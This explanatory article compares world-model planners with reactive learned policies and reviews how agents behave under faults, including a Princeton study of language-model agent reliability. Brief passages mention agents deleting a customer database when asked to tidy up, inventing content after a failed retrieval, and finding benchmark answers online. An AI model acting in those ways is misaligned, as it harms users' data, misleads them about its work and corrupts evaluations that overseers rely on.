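# Planning with a World Model or Acting from a Learned Policy: Which Makes Agents More Predictable Under Faults

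## Planners, reactive policies and the designs between them

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. It can choose its actions in two basic ways. A planner uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of several courses of action, then takes the one with the best predicted result. A reactive policy is a learned function that maps the current observation, and perhaps a short history, to an action, without comparing predicted results when it acts. Chess programs and many chemical plant controllers are planners. Many of the robot policies that laboratories now train on human demonstrations are reactive.

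People who build agents disagree about whether planners or reactive policies are easier to rely on when something breaks or conditions drift from those in training. A planner can work out a response to a situation nobody trained it for, but only as well as its model predicts that situation. A reactive policy has no explicit model that could be wrong, but it also has no way to check an action before taking it. Some of the disagreement is about words, because people apply "world model" and "planning" to designs that do different things when they choose an action.

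### Clearing a table

*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of a robot that has to clear a table and put the dishes in the sink. The *state* is everything about the robot, the dishes and the room that matters to the task at a given moment, including how firmly the gripper holds a plate. The robot receives only an *observation*, say two camera images and the angles of its joints, so a mug hidden behind a jug is part of the state but missing from the observation. An *action* is one command to the arm. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a common set-up in which a command consists of seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the hand and one for the gripper. The *reward* is a number that scores progress, with points for each dish in the sink and perhaps deductions for time, energy or breakages.

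A *policy* is whatever turns the robot's information into an action. Zhu writes it as $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$, where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, $g$ is the task, and $\sim$ means the policy may give probabilities over actions rather than one fixed action. A planner also has a policy under this definition, because its search is one way of computing $\pi$, so the word "reactive" is needed to distinguish reactive policies from planners.

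A *world model* predicts the next state or observation from the current one and a proposed action, written $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, where $\theta$ is the learned parameters. The difference between that prediction and what then happens is *model error*. The prediction can be an image, a list of object positions, the paths of a few tracked points, or a latent vector, which is a compressed code that only the network uses. Zhu also counts a learned representation of the scene as a world model, but planning needs the narrower definition. A video predictor that takes no action as input averages over whatever the people in its training clips did, so a planner can't use it to compare actions.

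Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the purpose of a model as giving *reversible* access to the dynamics. In a model, the robot can drop the plate, go back and try another grip, which it can't do after dropping a real plate.

### The planner's loop

Suppose the robot is about to lift a plate with a mug standing on it. A planner goes through the following steps.

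1. It proposes candidate action sequences, for instance 200 of them, each 15 commands long. The number of steps ahead is the *planning horizon*.
2. It runs each candidate through the world model. The model predicts the state after the first command, takes that prediction as its next starting point, adds the second command, and so on to the horizon. One imagined sequence of actions and predicted states is a *rollout*.
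3. It scores every rollout, by adding up predicted reward or by measuring how far the last predicted state is from the goal. A sequence in which the mug slides off scores badly, provided that the model predicts the slide.
4. It executes only the first action of the best sequence.
5. It takes a new observation and starts again from the top, which is *replanning*.

In Zhu's notation, the robot searches for the actions $a_t, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}$ that minimise $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+H}, z_g)]$, the expected distance between the latent state at the end of the horizon $H$ and the goal $z_g$. The model predicts each latent state $z_{k+1}$ from $z_k$ and $a_k$.

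Control engineers call this loop *model predictive control* (MPC). The controller solves a short planning problem, carries out the first action, then solves the problem again from the new state. The *cross-entropy method* searches for good action sequences by sampling many at random, keeping the few that score best, and drawing the next batch from around those. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of possible action sequences and runs most of its simulations on the branches that look promising so far.

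The planner discards fourteen of its fifteen planned commands because a prediction fifteen steps out rests on fourteen earlier predictions, and a new observation lets it replan from what actually happened. The parts of this loop can also fail separately. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a world model, which describes, from a planner, which chooses, and warns that conflating them obscures the source of a failure. If the mug ends up on the floor, the model may have had the friction wrong, the scoring rule may have included no penalty for breakages, or the search may never have included the safe grip.

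### A single pass

A reactive policy handles the same plate in fewer steps. A neural network takes the camera image and the instruction and outputs the command, without first predicting how the mug will move.

The most common large example is the *vision-language-action policy* (VLA), a robot policy that starts from a vision-language model, already trained on many images and texts, and maps pictures and an instruction directly to actions. Zhu describes two kinds of output. RT-2 and OpenVLA write the action as a string of discrete tokens, as a language model writes words. Diffusion Policy, which does not start from a vision-language model, refines random numbers over several rounds into a short sequence of movements. The network never compares the outcomes of different movements, although the sequence can look like a plan and the refinement can look like deliberation.

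Training explains why. The standard method is *behaviour cloning*, which adjusts the parameters to make the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible, that is, to maximise the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g)$ over all recorded steps. The formula contains actions and the situations in which people took them. Consequences appear nowhere in it. (A policy can also learn by trial and error from rewards, in which case consequences do shape it, though only during training.)

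*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) contrasts MPC, which solves an optimisation problem over an internal model at each time step, with a learned policy, which is an explicit function of the state. The optimal controller for a system with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, $a_t = -K_t s_t$, has features of both. An engineer computes the matrices $K_t$ in advance from a model of the system, but the running controller only multiplies the state by these matrices and makes no predictions. The matrices therefore stay the same if a motor weakens.

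### What runs while the agent acts

Asking whether an agent used a model is too coarse a way to distinguish these designs. The usual textbook division into model-based and model-free learning helps little, because it classifies algorithms by everything they do, including training. Moerland and colleagues classify methods by whether they use a model and whether they store a *global* solution, meaning a policy or value estimate that covers all states, or compute a *local* one for the present state and then discard it. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, does both, since it searches with the known rules and keeps a learned policy. For behaviour under a fault, it is more useful to ask whether a design predicts the consequences of actions, whether it compares alternatives, and whether it does these things while acting. The answers place designs along a scale instead of in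 two categories.

Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains with a world model but acts from a reactive policy. During training, it learns the model and improves its policy on trajectories imagined inside it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes this as background planning and notes that Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, used its model for MPC instead. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, reports that the third generation of Dreamer beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with one configuration. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, the later Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft purely from recorded data. When Dreamer acts, part of the world model still condenses past observations into a latent state, but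 the agent does not roll that state forward to test actions, so having a world model does not enable it to foresee trouble at run time.

MuZero, another DeepMind agent, does search while it acts. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues gave it no game rules. One network turns the observation into a hidden state, a second predicts the next hidden state and the reward for a proposed action, and a third estimates from any hidden state which moves look good and how well the game is going. Monte Carlo tree search runs over these predictions, with 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that MuZero judges a position with its learned value estimate, whereas older versions of tree search play out random moves. Training only requires the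 hidden states to yield the right rewards, values and moves, not to match real boards or screens, so someone inspecting the search would not find a sequence of legible positions.

The same trained MuZero network can also act as more of a planner or more of a reactive policy, depending on how many search simulations its operator gives it time to run. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation in Atari, so that the agent played on the policy network alone, and it still performed well. More simulations helped a little, and the gain levelled off at around 100. Planning made much more difference in Go.

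The labels mislead most with *world action models* (WAMs), robot policies that grow out of video-prediction models and generate future observations along with actions. Zhu's algebra shows where the ambiguity comes from. The joint probability of the next observation and the action splits in two ways:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g)\, p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}, g).$$

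The robot can be interpreted as picking an action and predicting its effect, or as imagining a suitable next frame and inferring the action that would produce it. Under either interpretation, it doesn't compare two actions and reject one.

Existing WAMs cover most of the scale. According to *ZimaBlue* (2026), DreamZero generates video and actions jointly, while LingBot-VA interleaves them; both predict while acting but don't search among alternatives. Fast-WAM learns from video prediction during training but, by Zhu's account, acts without generating future frames and gets results competitive with those of models that do. *Physical AI* (2026) describes GR-1 similarly: video prediction shapes its representation, but only the actions are necessary in use. According to the same survey, Cosmos Policy predicts future observations and values and uses them to evaluate candidate actions, which makes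 it a planner in the full sense. Zhang and colleagues define a WAM by the coupling of action and prediction *during inference*, but they strain this definition by also admitting designs in which prediction is only an extra training task. The label "WAM" on a robot's data sheet therefore doesn't establish whether the robot predicts anything while it clears the table, let alone how well it copes with a changed scene.

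Language-model agents have a similar ambiguity. A model that continues a transcript works as a policy when the next item is an action and as a world model when the next item is an observation, with the same network and training objective in both cases. Zhu cites WebDreamer as an example of using a language model as a simulator, to predict what a web page would do before the agent commits to a step. Writing out a plan in prose and following it is different, because an agent need not compare predicted outcomes to write a plan.

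Some agents have no separate world model but seem to plan anyway. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it could in principle run a search across several steps. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bush and colleagues (2025) as a sign of such emergent planning. We therefore can't tell from the architecture alone whether to class these agents as planners, reactive policies or something in between.

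| Design | Predicts consequences | Compares alternatives | While acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA from behaviour cloning | no | no | neither |
| Linear controller with precomputed gains | in the design office | in the design office | neither |
| Dreamer | yes | in training | neither |
| Fast-WAM, GR-1 | in training | no | neither |
| DreamZero, LingBot-VA | yes | no | predicts only |
| Cosmos Policy, when it scores candidates | yes | yes | both |
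| MuZero with search | yes, as rewards and values | yes | both |
| MPC | yes | yes | both |
| Recurrent agent without a separate model | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps |

### The older dispute, and a theorem

The argument over whether an agent needs a model is much older than these systems. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects with trying out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers built such models by hand. *Business World Model* (2026) recounts how Fikes and Nilsson (1971) encoded each action as an operator with preconditions and effects, so that planning became a search through descriptions of the world. For example, "pick up the mug" would require an empty gripper and a mug within reach, and would result in the gripper holding the mug. The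 program chains operators together until the description matches the goal. The plan depends on an accurate description, so if someone moves the mug after the program has read the scene, the plan still sends the arm to the old spot.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected this approach in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarise his view, the world is its own best model, and intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action with no explicit internal description. A robot that looks again at every step has no stored description that can become outdated. Brooks's own robots ran on hand-built layers of simple behaviours rather than learned networks, so he was not arguing for VLAs, but today's reactive policies are the closest successors to his approach. Richens and colleagues think that the success of model-free agents over a wide range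 of tasks largely supports his view. MPC combines the two approaches, since it searches through a model and also looks again at every step. Brooks's position seems weakest in the case of the mug behind the jug, which a robot cannot see however many times it looks from the same angle.

Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent cannot take Brooks's shortcut. They consider an agent that accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. They prove that an outsider can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the choices of any such agent.

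The proof works by offering the agent bets. Say that an observer wants to know how often a wet plate slips when the robot lifts it. The observer sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways: press the left button first and then drop the plate at most $k$ times in the next $m$ lifts, or press the right button first and then drop it more than $k$ times. A competent agent presses the button that goes with the likelier outcome. With $k$ at zero and a slippery plate it presses right. As the observer raises $k$, the agent at some point switches to left, and the value of $k/m$ at the switch is close to the true probability of a slip. Nobody has to look inside the network. The error for a transition with true probability $P$ is at most

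$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and goals 101 sub-goals deep, a slip probability of 0.2 can be estimated to within about 0.06. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the dynamics with low average error even from agents that failed completely on some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of the state, though the reconstruction is less accurate for agents that randomise.

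Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. A gigantic table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, even though using it involves no planning. An outsider with enough bets can extract the world model, but the agent may never use it in that form. Dreamer's policy and a full MPC controller could therefore both pass the test, despite their different places on the scale. The theorem also doesn't cover every agent. Richens and colleagues show that an agent which is optimal only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model, and a robot that can do a dozen household chores has not shown competence on anything like the range of goals in the proof.

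The theorem's limitations matter more for faults. Its bound is loose for rare events. At the same $\delta$ and depth, the estimated probability of a transition that occurs once in a thousand lifts, such as a gripper finger snapping, may be wrong by nearly 0.005, almost five times the true value of 0.001. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may not need to learn such transitions. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other and that the transition probabilities never change. A snapped finger violates the first assumption if the state includes the damage, because the agent cannot return to a state with an intact finger, and the second if it does not, because the transition probabilities change when the finger snaps.

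## What counts as a fault and what counts as predictable

A *fault* is a defect in some part of the agent, including its body, tools or model, such as a snapped gripper finger. If the robot then drops a plate, that is a *failure* of the task. Either can happen without the other, since a robot with a snapped finger may still manage the cutlery and a robot with no fault may drop a greasy plate.

This vocabulary comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults, errors and failures as separate threats to a system. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* arranges them in a chain, in which an activated fault produces an error that propagates until the system fails. "Error" here means any wrong internal state, so it is broader than model error. Suppose a joint sensor reads two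 degrees too high near the end of its range. The fault has no effect while the robot clears the near side of the table. When the robot reaches for a plate on the far side, it misjudges the position of its hand and knocks over a jug.

Whether an outcome counts as a failure depends on what the agent was supposed to do. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell write in *Dependability and its Threats* that a system can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification describes its function badly. If a robot told to put the dishes in the sink chips a mug on the way, it has followed the instruction, but its owner will still call this a failure.

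The standard is even less settled for language-model agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They don't think this definition applies to these agents yet, because nobody has specified what counts as a failure, which requests the agents will receive or what conditions they will run in. For instance, an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route.

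### A worn motor, fog and a renamed parameter

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and the conditions it is used in, whether or not anything is broken. It often occurs together with a fault, so it helps to check separately whether a part is defective and whether conditions have changed since training.

A worn motor is usually both a fault and a shift from the training conditions. It is a fault because the motor no longer delivers its rated force, and a shift because the robot learned with an unworn motor. If the demonstrators had used a robot with the same worn motor, there would be a fault but no shift. Fitting a new motor would then repair the fault and create a shift.

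Fog is a shift for a robot that learned in clear air, and no part of the robot is defective. Rabanser and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for car makers, as covering sensor limitations that cause failures even when every component works as designed. If a broken seal lets moisture onto the lens, the camera has a fault, but the image may look the same as in fog. An agent that sees only the image can't then tell the two cases apart. The difference matters to whoever decides whether to replace the camera or wait for better weather.

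In the renamed-parameter example, an airline's booking tool might change a field's name from "reservation_id" to "reservationId". Rabanser and colleagues count this as a change in the environment, not a fault, and their test supports this. The agent receives a tool description with the new name, and the test software translates the agent's calls back to the old one, so the underlying tool works as before. If the airline had changed the tool without updating the description, the agent would be working from false documentation, which would be a defect in its tools and therefore a fault.

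### Where a fault strikes

A planner depends on its estimate of the current state, its world model, its scoring rule, its search and the hardware that carries out its commands. A reactive policy depends on its input, its network and the same hardware. The location of a fault determines which of these parts it affects.

An *actuator* fault changes what a command does. If a shoulder motor delivers 70% of the force it should, the planner's perception of the table and its goal are still correct, but its world model predicts that the arm will rise further than it does. Replanning after each step corrects for the shortfall, but the model will make the same error in its next prediction. In a reactive policy, the network works as before, but its commands have less effect. The next image then shows an arm that is lower than usual at this stage of the lift, and the policy can handle this if its training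 included arms that lagged. With a planner, a designer can also use a growing gap between predictions and results as an alarm. This isn't possible with a plain reactive policy, because it makes no predictions.

Faults in the *dynamics*, such as a bent finger or a loose joint, change how the body responds to forces. They reach the same parts as actuator faults do, but the damage can be harder to describe. A weak motor scales down one command, while a loose joint can change the effect of every command and even make the arm move when it receives none. (A heavier set of plates also changes the dynamics, but it is a shift and not a fault.)

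A *sensor* fault affects the input to both designs. Suppose someone knocks the camera and every object now appears two centimetres to the left of where it is. The planner starts each rollout from the wrong positions, so even with a perfect world model and an exhaustive search, it produces a plan that suits those positions instead of the real ones. Taking another image doesn't help, because it has the same offset. The reactive policy also chooses a command that suits the wrong positions. If the camera drops a frame, the planner has an advantage because its model can predict what the missing image would have shown, though a reactive policy with some memory may manage this too.

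An *outside tool*, such as a search engine or a payment service, works as both an actuator and a sensor. When an agent requests a refund and the request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the customer has the money. A planner can deal with this only if its world model includes the possibility that a call took effect without a reply. A reactive language-model agent gets an error message in its transcript and continues in whatever way its training made likely. Faults are harder to handle when they go unnoticed. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research assistant that takes a server error to mean that there are no results, or makes up the content it couldn't retrieve.

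Only an agent with a world model can have a fault in the *world model itself*. If the model has the wrong friction for wet plates, every rollout with a wet plate contains the mistake, and the search uses those rollouts to rank its candidates. A purely reactive policy avoids this fault, but its network can have an equivalent defect if the demonstrators never handled wet plates. A policy like Dreamer's, which trains inside a world model, can also learn that model's mistakes and keep them after the model has stopped making predictions.

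*Late computation* mainly affects planners, because rollouts take time. If the processor overheats and slows to half speed, the planner has to act on an unfinished search or send its command late. An unfinished search can be good enough, as MuZero's Atari results with a single simulation suggest. A late command is more dangerous, because the planner chose it for a state that has already passed. A reactive policy does roughly the same computation for every command, so its delay is easier to predict, though a large VLA on a slow processor can also be late.

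### Four meanings of "predictable"

*Repeatability* means that the same situation leads to the same behaviour and outcome on every run. A network with fixed parameters and no randomness comes close to this. *Forecastability* means that an outside observer can say in advance what the agent will do. A repeatable agent can lack it, since someone who has never watched the network handle a wet plate may be unable to predict what it will do with one, even if it would do the same thing every time. A planner that samples its candidates at random can have a forecastable outcome without repeatable actions. It may clear the table in a different order every evening, but anyone familiar with it can forecast that the dishes will end up in the sink.

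Researchers must partly choose how similar two situations have to be to count as "the same." Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by rerunning an identical task, and treat a reworded instruction as a test of robustness. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency under changes that preserve meaning, so its definition covers rewording. This looser definition is more practical in robotics, where no two situations are identical.

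*Failure calibration* means that the agent's stated or measured confidence matches how often it succeeds. An agent that has a 60% chance of solving each task and reports 60% confidence each time is well calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance whether a particular run will succeed. A robot that drops every wet plate while reporting 95% confidence is repeatable but badly calibrated.

*Bounded harm* means that the worst result of a failure stays within a stated limit. A robot arm whose motors are too weak to break a plate can meet this condition even if it flails unpredictably. An agent that deletes the customer database whenever someone asks it to tidy up is repeatable, and its behavior is forecastable once someone has seen it happen. Even if it correctly reported that it was about to fail, the harm would be just as great.

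A fault can remove one of these properties without affecting the others. After a motor wears out, a deterministic policy still behaves the same way on every run, but a confidence estimate made before the wear is now too high. With a loose cable, the policy is still the same fixed function, but its inputs vary from run to run, so the robot as a whole is no longer repeatable.

### Measuring reliability in language-model agents

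Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton turned ideas like these into twelve metrics and applied them to language-model agents. They published a preprint covering 14 models in February 2026 and a final version covering 15 at the ICML conference later that year. They derived four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) from the practices of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

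Their terms overlap only partly with the four meanings above. Their "consistency" is repeatability, and their "predictability" is only failure calibration, because it concerns whether the agent's confidence matches its results. Their "safety" means limited severity when something goes wrong, which is close to bounded harm. Their "robustness" measures how much performance declines when conditions change, and it includes their fault tests. None of the twelve metrics covers forecastability, since no outside observer tries to predict what an agent will do.

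Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used only GAIA's validation split, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and changes in server load. They also ran the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with altered data formats and with artificial tool faults. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reports that the first version took 500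 benchmark runs and that the group fixed its list of metrics before running them.

*Outcome consistency* measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, the final version scores that task as

$$(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

and averages these scores over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and an even split contributes 0.

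*Trajectory consistency* measures how similar an agent's actions are across runs, and has two parts. The distributional part compares how often each type of action occurs. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs, which is 0 when their action frequencies match. The sequential part compares the order of actions. It is 1 minus the average of $d_{\text{lev}}(a^{(i)}, a^{(j)})/\max(|a^{(i)}|, |a^{(j)}|)$, where $d_{\text{lev}}$ is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one action sequence into the other. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the policy and issues a refund, and on the next run does the same but checks the policy first. The action frequencies are identical, so the distributional score is 1. Two of the three steps differ, so the sequential score is 1/3. Princeton's *Methodology* adds that only successful runs are compared,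 and takes the square root of the divergence.

*Fault robustness* divides accuracy under artificial faults by normal accuracy, with a ceiling of 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

For failure calibration, the main measure is a version of the *Brier score*. After each task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded from 0 to 100, which gives a number $c_i$ between 0 and 1. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score over $N$ attempts is

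$$P_{\text{brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

It rewards agents for *calibration*, which means being right about 80% of the time when they state 80% confidence, and for *discrimination*, which means giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. The rating comes after the agent has finished, so a user can use it to choose which refunds to check, but it can't prevent a wrong one.

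The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. They reason that an average would make an agent look good even if it behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their safety score has the same weakness, because such an agent would still get 0.99. The score measures expected harm and does not establish a bound on it. A designer would need some kind of guarantee for that.

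### Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time

In a hypothetical test, two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and each succeeds in 30 of its 50 runs. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four. The erratic agent solves each task in three of its five attempts.

Every task contributes 1 for the steady agent, so its outcome consistency is 1.0. For the erratic agent, every task contributes $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$, so its outcome consistency is 0.04, the lowest score possible with five runs. An owner can give the steady agent its six tasks and do the other four by hand, but can't safely give the erratic agent any of the tasks.

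The preprint's formula would have been less informative. It scored each task as

$$1 - \frac{\hat\sigma_t^2}{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)+\epsilon},$$

where $\hat\sigma_t^2$ is the sample variance over $K$ runs and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Sample variance divides by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which for results of 0 and 1 makes it exactly $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$. The success rate cancels out, so every task with mixed results scores $-1/(K-1)$ (ignoring $\epsilon$), or $-0.25$ with five runs. The software clipped negative scores to 0, so a task with four successes in five got the same score as one with three. The preprint's outcome consistency was therefore just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results page, credits four readers with independently pointing out the mistake. Under the corrected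 formula, four successes in five score 0.36.

The corrected metric still partly depends on capability, although Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of it. An agent with average success rate $a$ can't score below $(2a-1)^2$, because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. This floor is 0.04 at 60% success and 0.64 at 90%. Chance also raises the scores when there are only five runs. An agent with a 60% chance on every attempt would sometimes succeed in four or five of the runs by luck, so its expected score would be about 0.23 rather than 0.04.

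Repeatability also makes good failure calibration easier, but doesn't guarantee it. If the steady agent reports 100% confidence on its six tasks and 0% on the others, its Brier score is 1. If it reports 60% every time, its score is 0.76. The erratic agent also scores 0.76 by reporting 60% every time, and it can't do better unless something during a run indicates how that run will end.

### How the fifteen agents scored

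The tracker gives these ranges for the 15 agents over both benchmarks:

| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Trajectory consistency, types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Trajectory consistency, order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
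| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 for faults, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most models handle genuine technical failures well and are more vulnerable to rewording. However, the test was mild. The software gives each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, and 90% of these faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, which all produce explicit errors. The rest are truncated, malformed or empty responses. As printed, the code then retries the call up to three times before returning anything to the agent, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working. All three fail with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.105$, so only about 2.1% of calls return a fault to the agent, and about 0.2% return a truncated, malformed or empty response. An agent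 that makes 20 calls per task would encounter no faults in roughly two tasks out of three.

A weak agent can also score well on this ratio. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has a fault robustness of 1.00, which only means that the faults didn't make it any worse. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations cover a small part of what agents encounter in use. The results seem to show that current agents tolerate rare, short-lived and mostly obvious tool errors. They provide little evidence about tools that stay broken or return plausible wrong values, and none about faults in motors, sensors or world models. The study also used one agent design per benchmark and did not vary whether the agent planned, so it can't show whether planning changes the response to a fault.

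Across repeated runs, the agents were better at choosing the same types of action than at taking them in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues call this "what but not when" and attribute it to limits in the agents' planning. That explanation goes beyond the evidence, since two orders can work equally well and a planner with a random search would also vary. They acknowledge that varied routes can help an agent get around obstacles. They also found, more surprisingly, that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. In the preprint, they reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but they calculated those figures with the faulty formula, so the higher range in the table isn't evidence of progress.

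Failure calibration was the weakest area. An agent that answered "50" every time would have a Brier score of 0.75, and nine of the 15 agents scored lower, which is worse. The Claude models are the best calibrated. Newer models are better calibrated than older ones, but they haven't consistently improved at identifying which of their answers are wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was almost no help in predicting whether they had succeeded. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, had a discrimination score of only 0.54. The least successful agent was fairly repeatable, with an outcome consistency of 0.80, but its low success rate alone guaranteed about 0.44. It was very poor at recognising its failures, with a Brier score of 0.43.

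Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. The preprint described most violations as low or moderate in severity, but in the tracker's current figures, nine of the 15 agents have an average severity above the weight for "medium". A language model, GPT-4o, judged these violations, and Rabanser and colleagues list its reliability among their concerns.

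The Princeton group found that reliability improved only slightly over about two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where the group found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. For the final version, the group also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies of the benchmark online, which is a reason to trust the newer GAIA results more than the preprint's.

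An agent's accuracy on working equipment doesn't establish how it will behave once the equipment breaks, so even a very accurate agent may be unreliable under faults. Rabanser and colleagues accept in principle that reliability would stop mattering if agents were accurate enough, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But they think unsupervised high-stakes work would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach them.

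## Whether actions repeat and whether an observer can foresee them

A planner can act differently each time it faces the same situation, even if its model, scoring rule and search procedure stay the same. Many planners draw their candidate action sequences at random, so each search examines a different set. If each search tries 200 random ways to lift a plate with a mug on it, one may include the gentle grip and the next may miss it. Engineers can remove this variation by starting the random-number generator from the same seed every time.

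Fixing the random seed doesn't make a planner's actions repeatable if a time limit ends the search. A robot that must send a command every 50 milliseconds may finish 200 rollouts in one cycle and only 170 in the next, because another program was using the processor. If the best candidate was number 185, the shorter search misses it and the robot does something else. A fixed number of simulations, such as MuZero's 800 per search in board games, avoids this problem, but then the time per move varies.

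### Two nearly equal routes

Differences between searches matter most when two plans are almost equally good. Suppose the robot can carry a plate around the left of a jug, which is worth 10.0, or around the right, which is worth 9.9. Each search estimates both values with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between the two estimates then has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.283$, so the worse route wins with probability

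$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.1}{0.283}\right) = \Phi(-0.354) \approx 0.36,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

The robot would take the same route on two successive evenings with a probability of only $0.36^2 + 0.64^2 \approx 0.54$. This poor repeatability lowers the average score by only 0.036 points. If the route on the right were worth 9.0 instead, the robot would choose it about once in 5,000 searches. Such randomness therefore mostly affects choices that make little difference, provided that the planner's scores are right. Someone who only wants the plate to arrive can ignore it, but it matters to a person standing to the right of the jug, who may be in the robot's way.

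Averaging 25 rollouts per route would cut the 36% to about 4%, but take 25 times as much computation. Replanning makes the problem worse, because the robot faces the same choice at every step. If it takes five steps towards the jug, with fresh noise at each, it sticks to one route in only 11% of cases. In practice, though, the gap between the routes usually grows once the robot has moved to one side. Designers can also start each search from the previous plan, or subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that changes course. With a penalty of 0.5, the chance that a single search moves the robot from the left route to the right one falls from 36% to under 2%.

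The penalty also makes the planner slower to abandon a plan after a fault. If a weak motor lowers the left route's value to 9.7, the right route becomes better by 0.2, but the robot would still stay on the left in about 86% of searches.

Without a penalty, a planner can switch plans abruptly even if its scores contain no noise. It always takes the plan with the highest score, so a fault that changes the scores by slightly more than 0.1 moves the robot's whole path to the other side of the jug. An observer who knows the fault is small therefore can't infer that the robot's behaviour will change only slightly.

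### Variation in reactive policies

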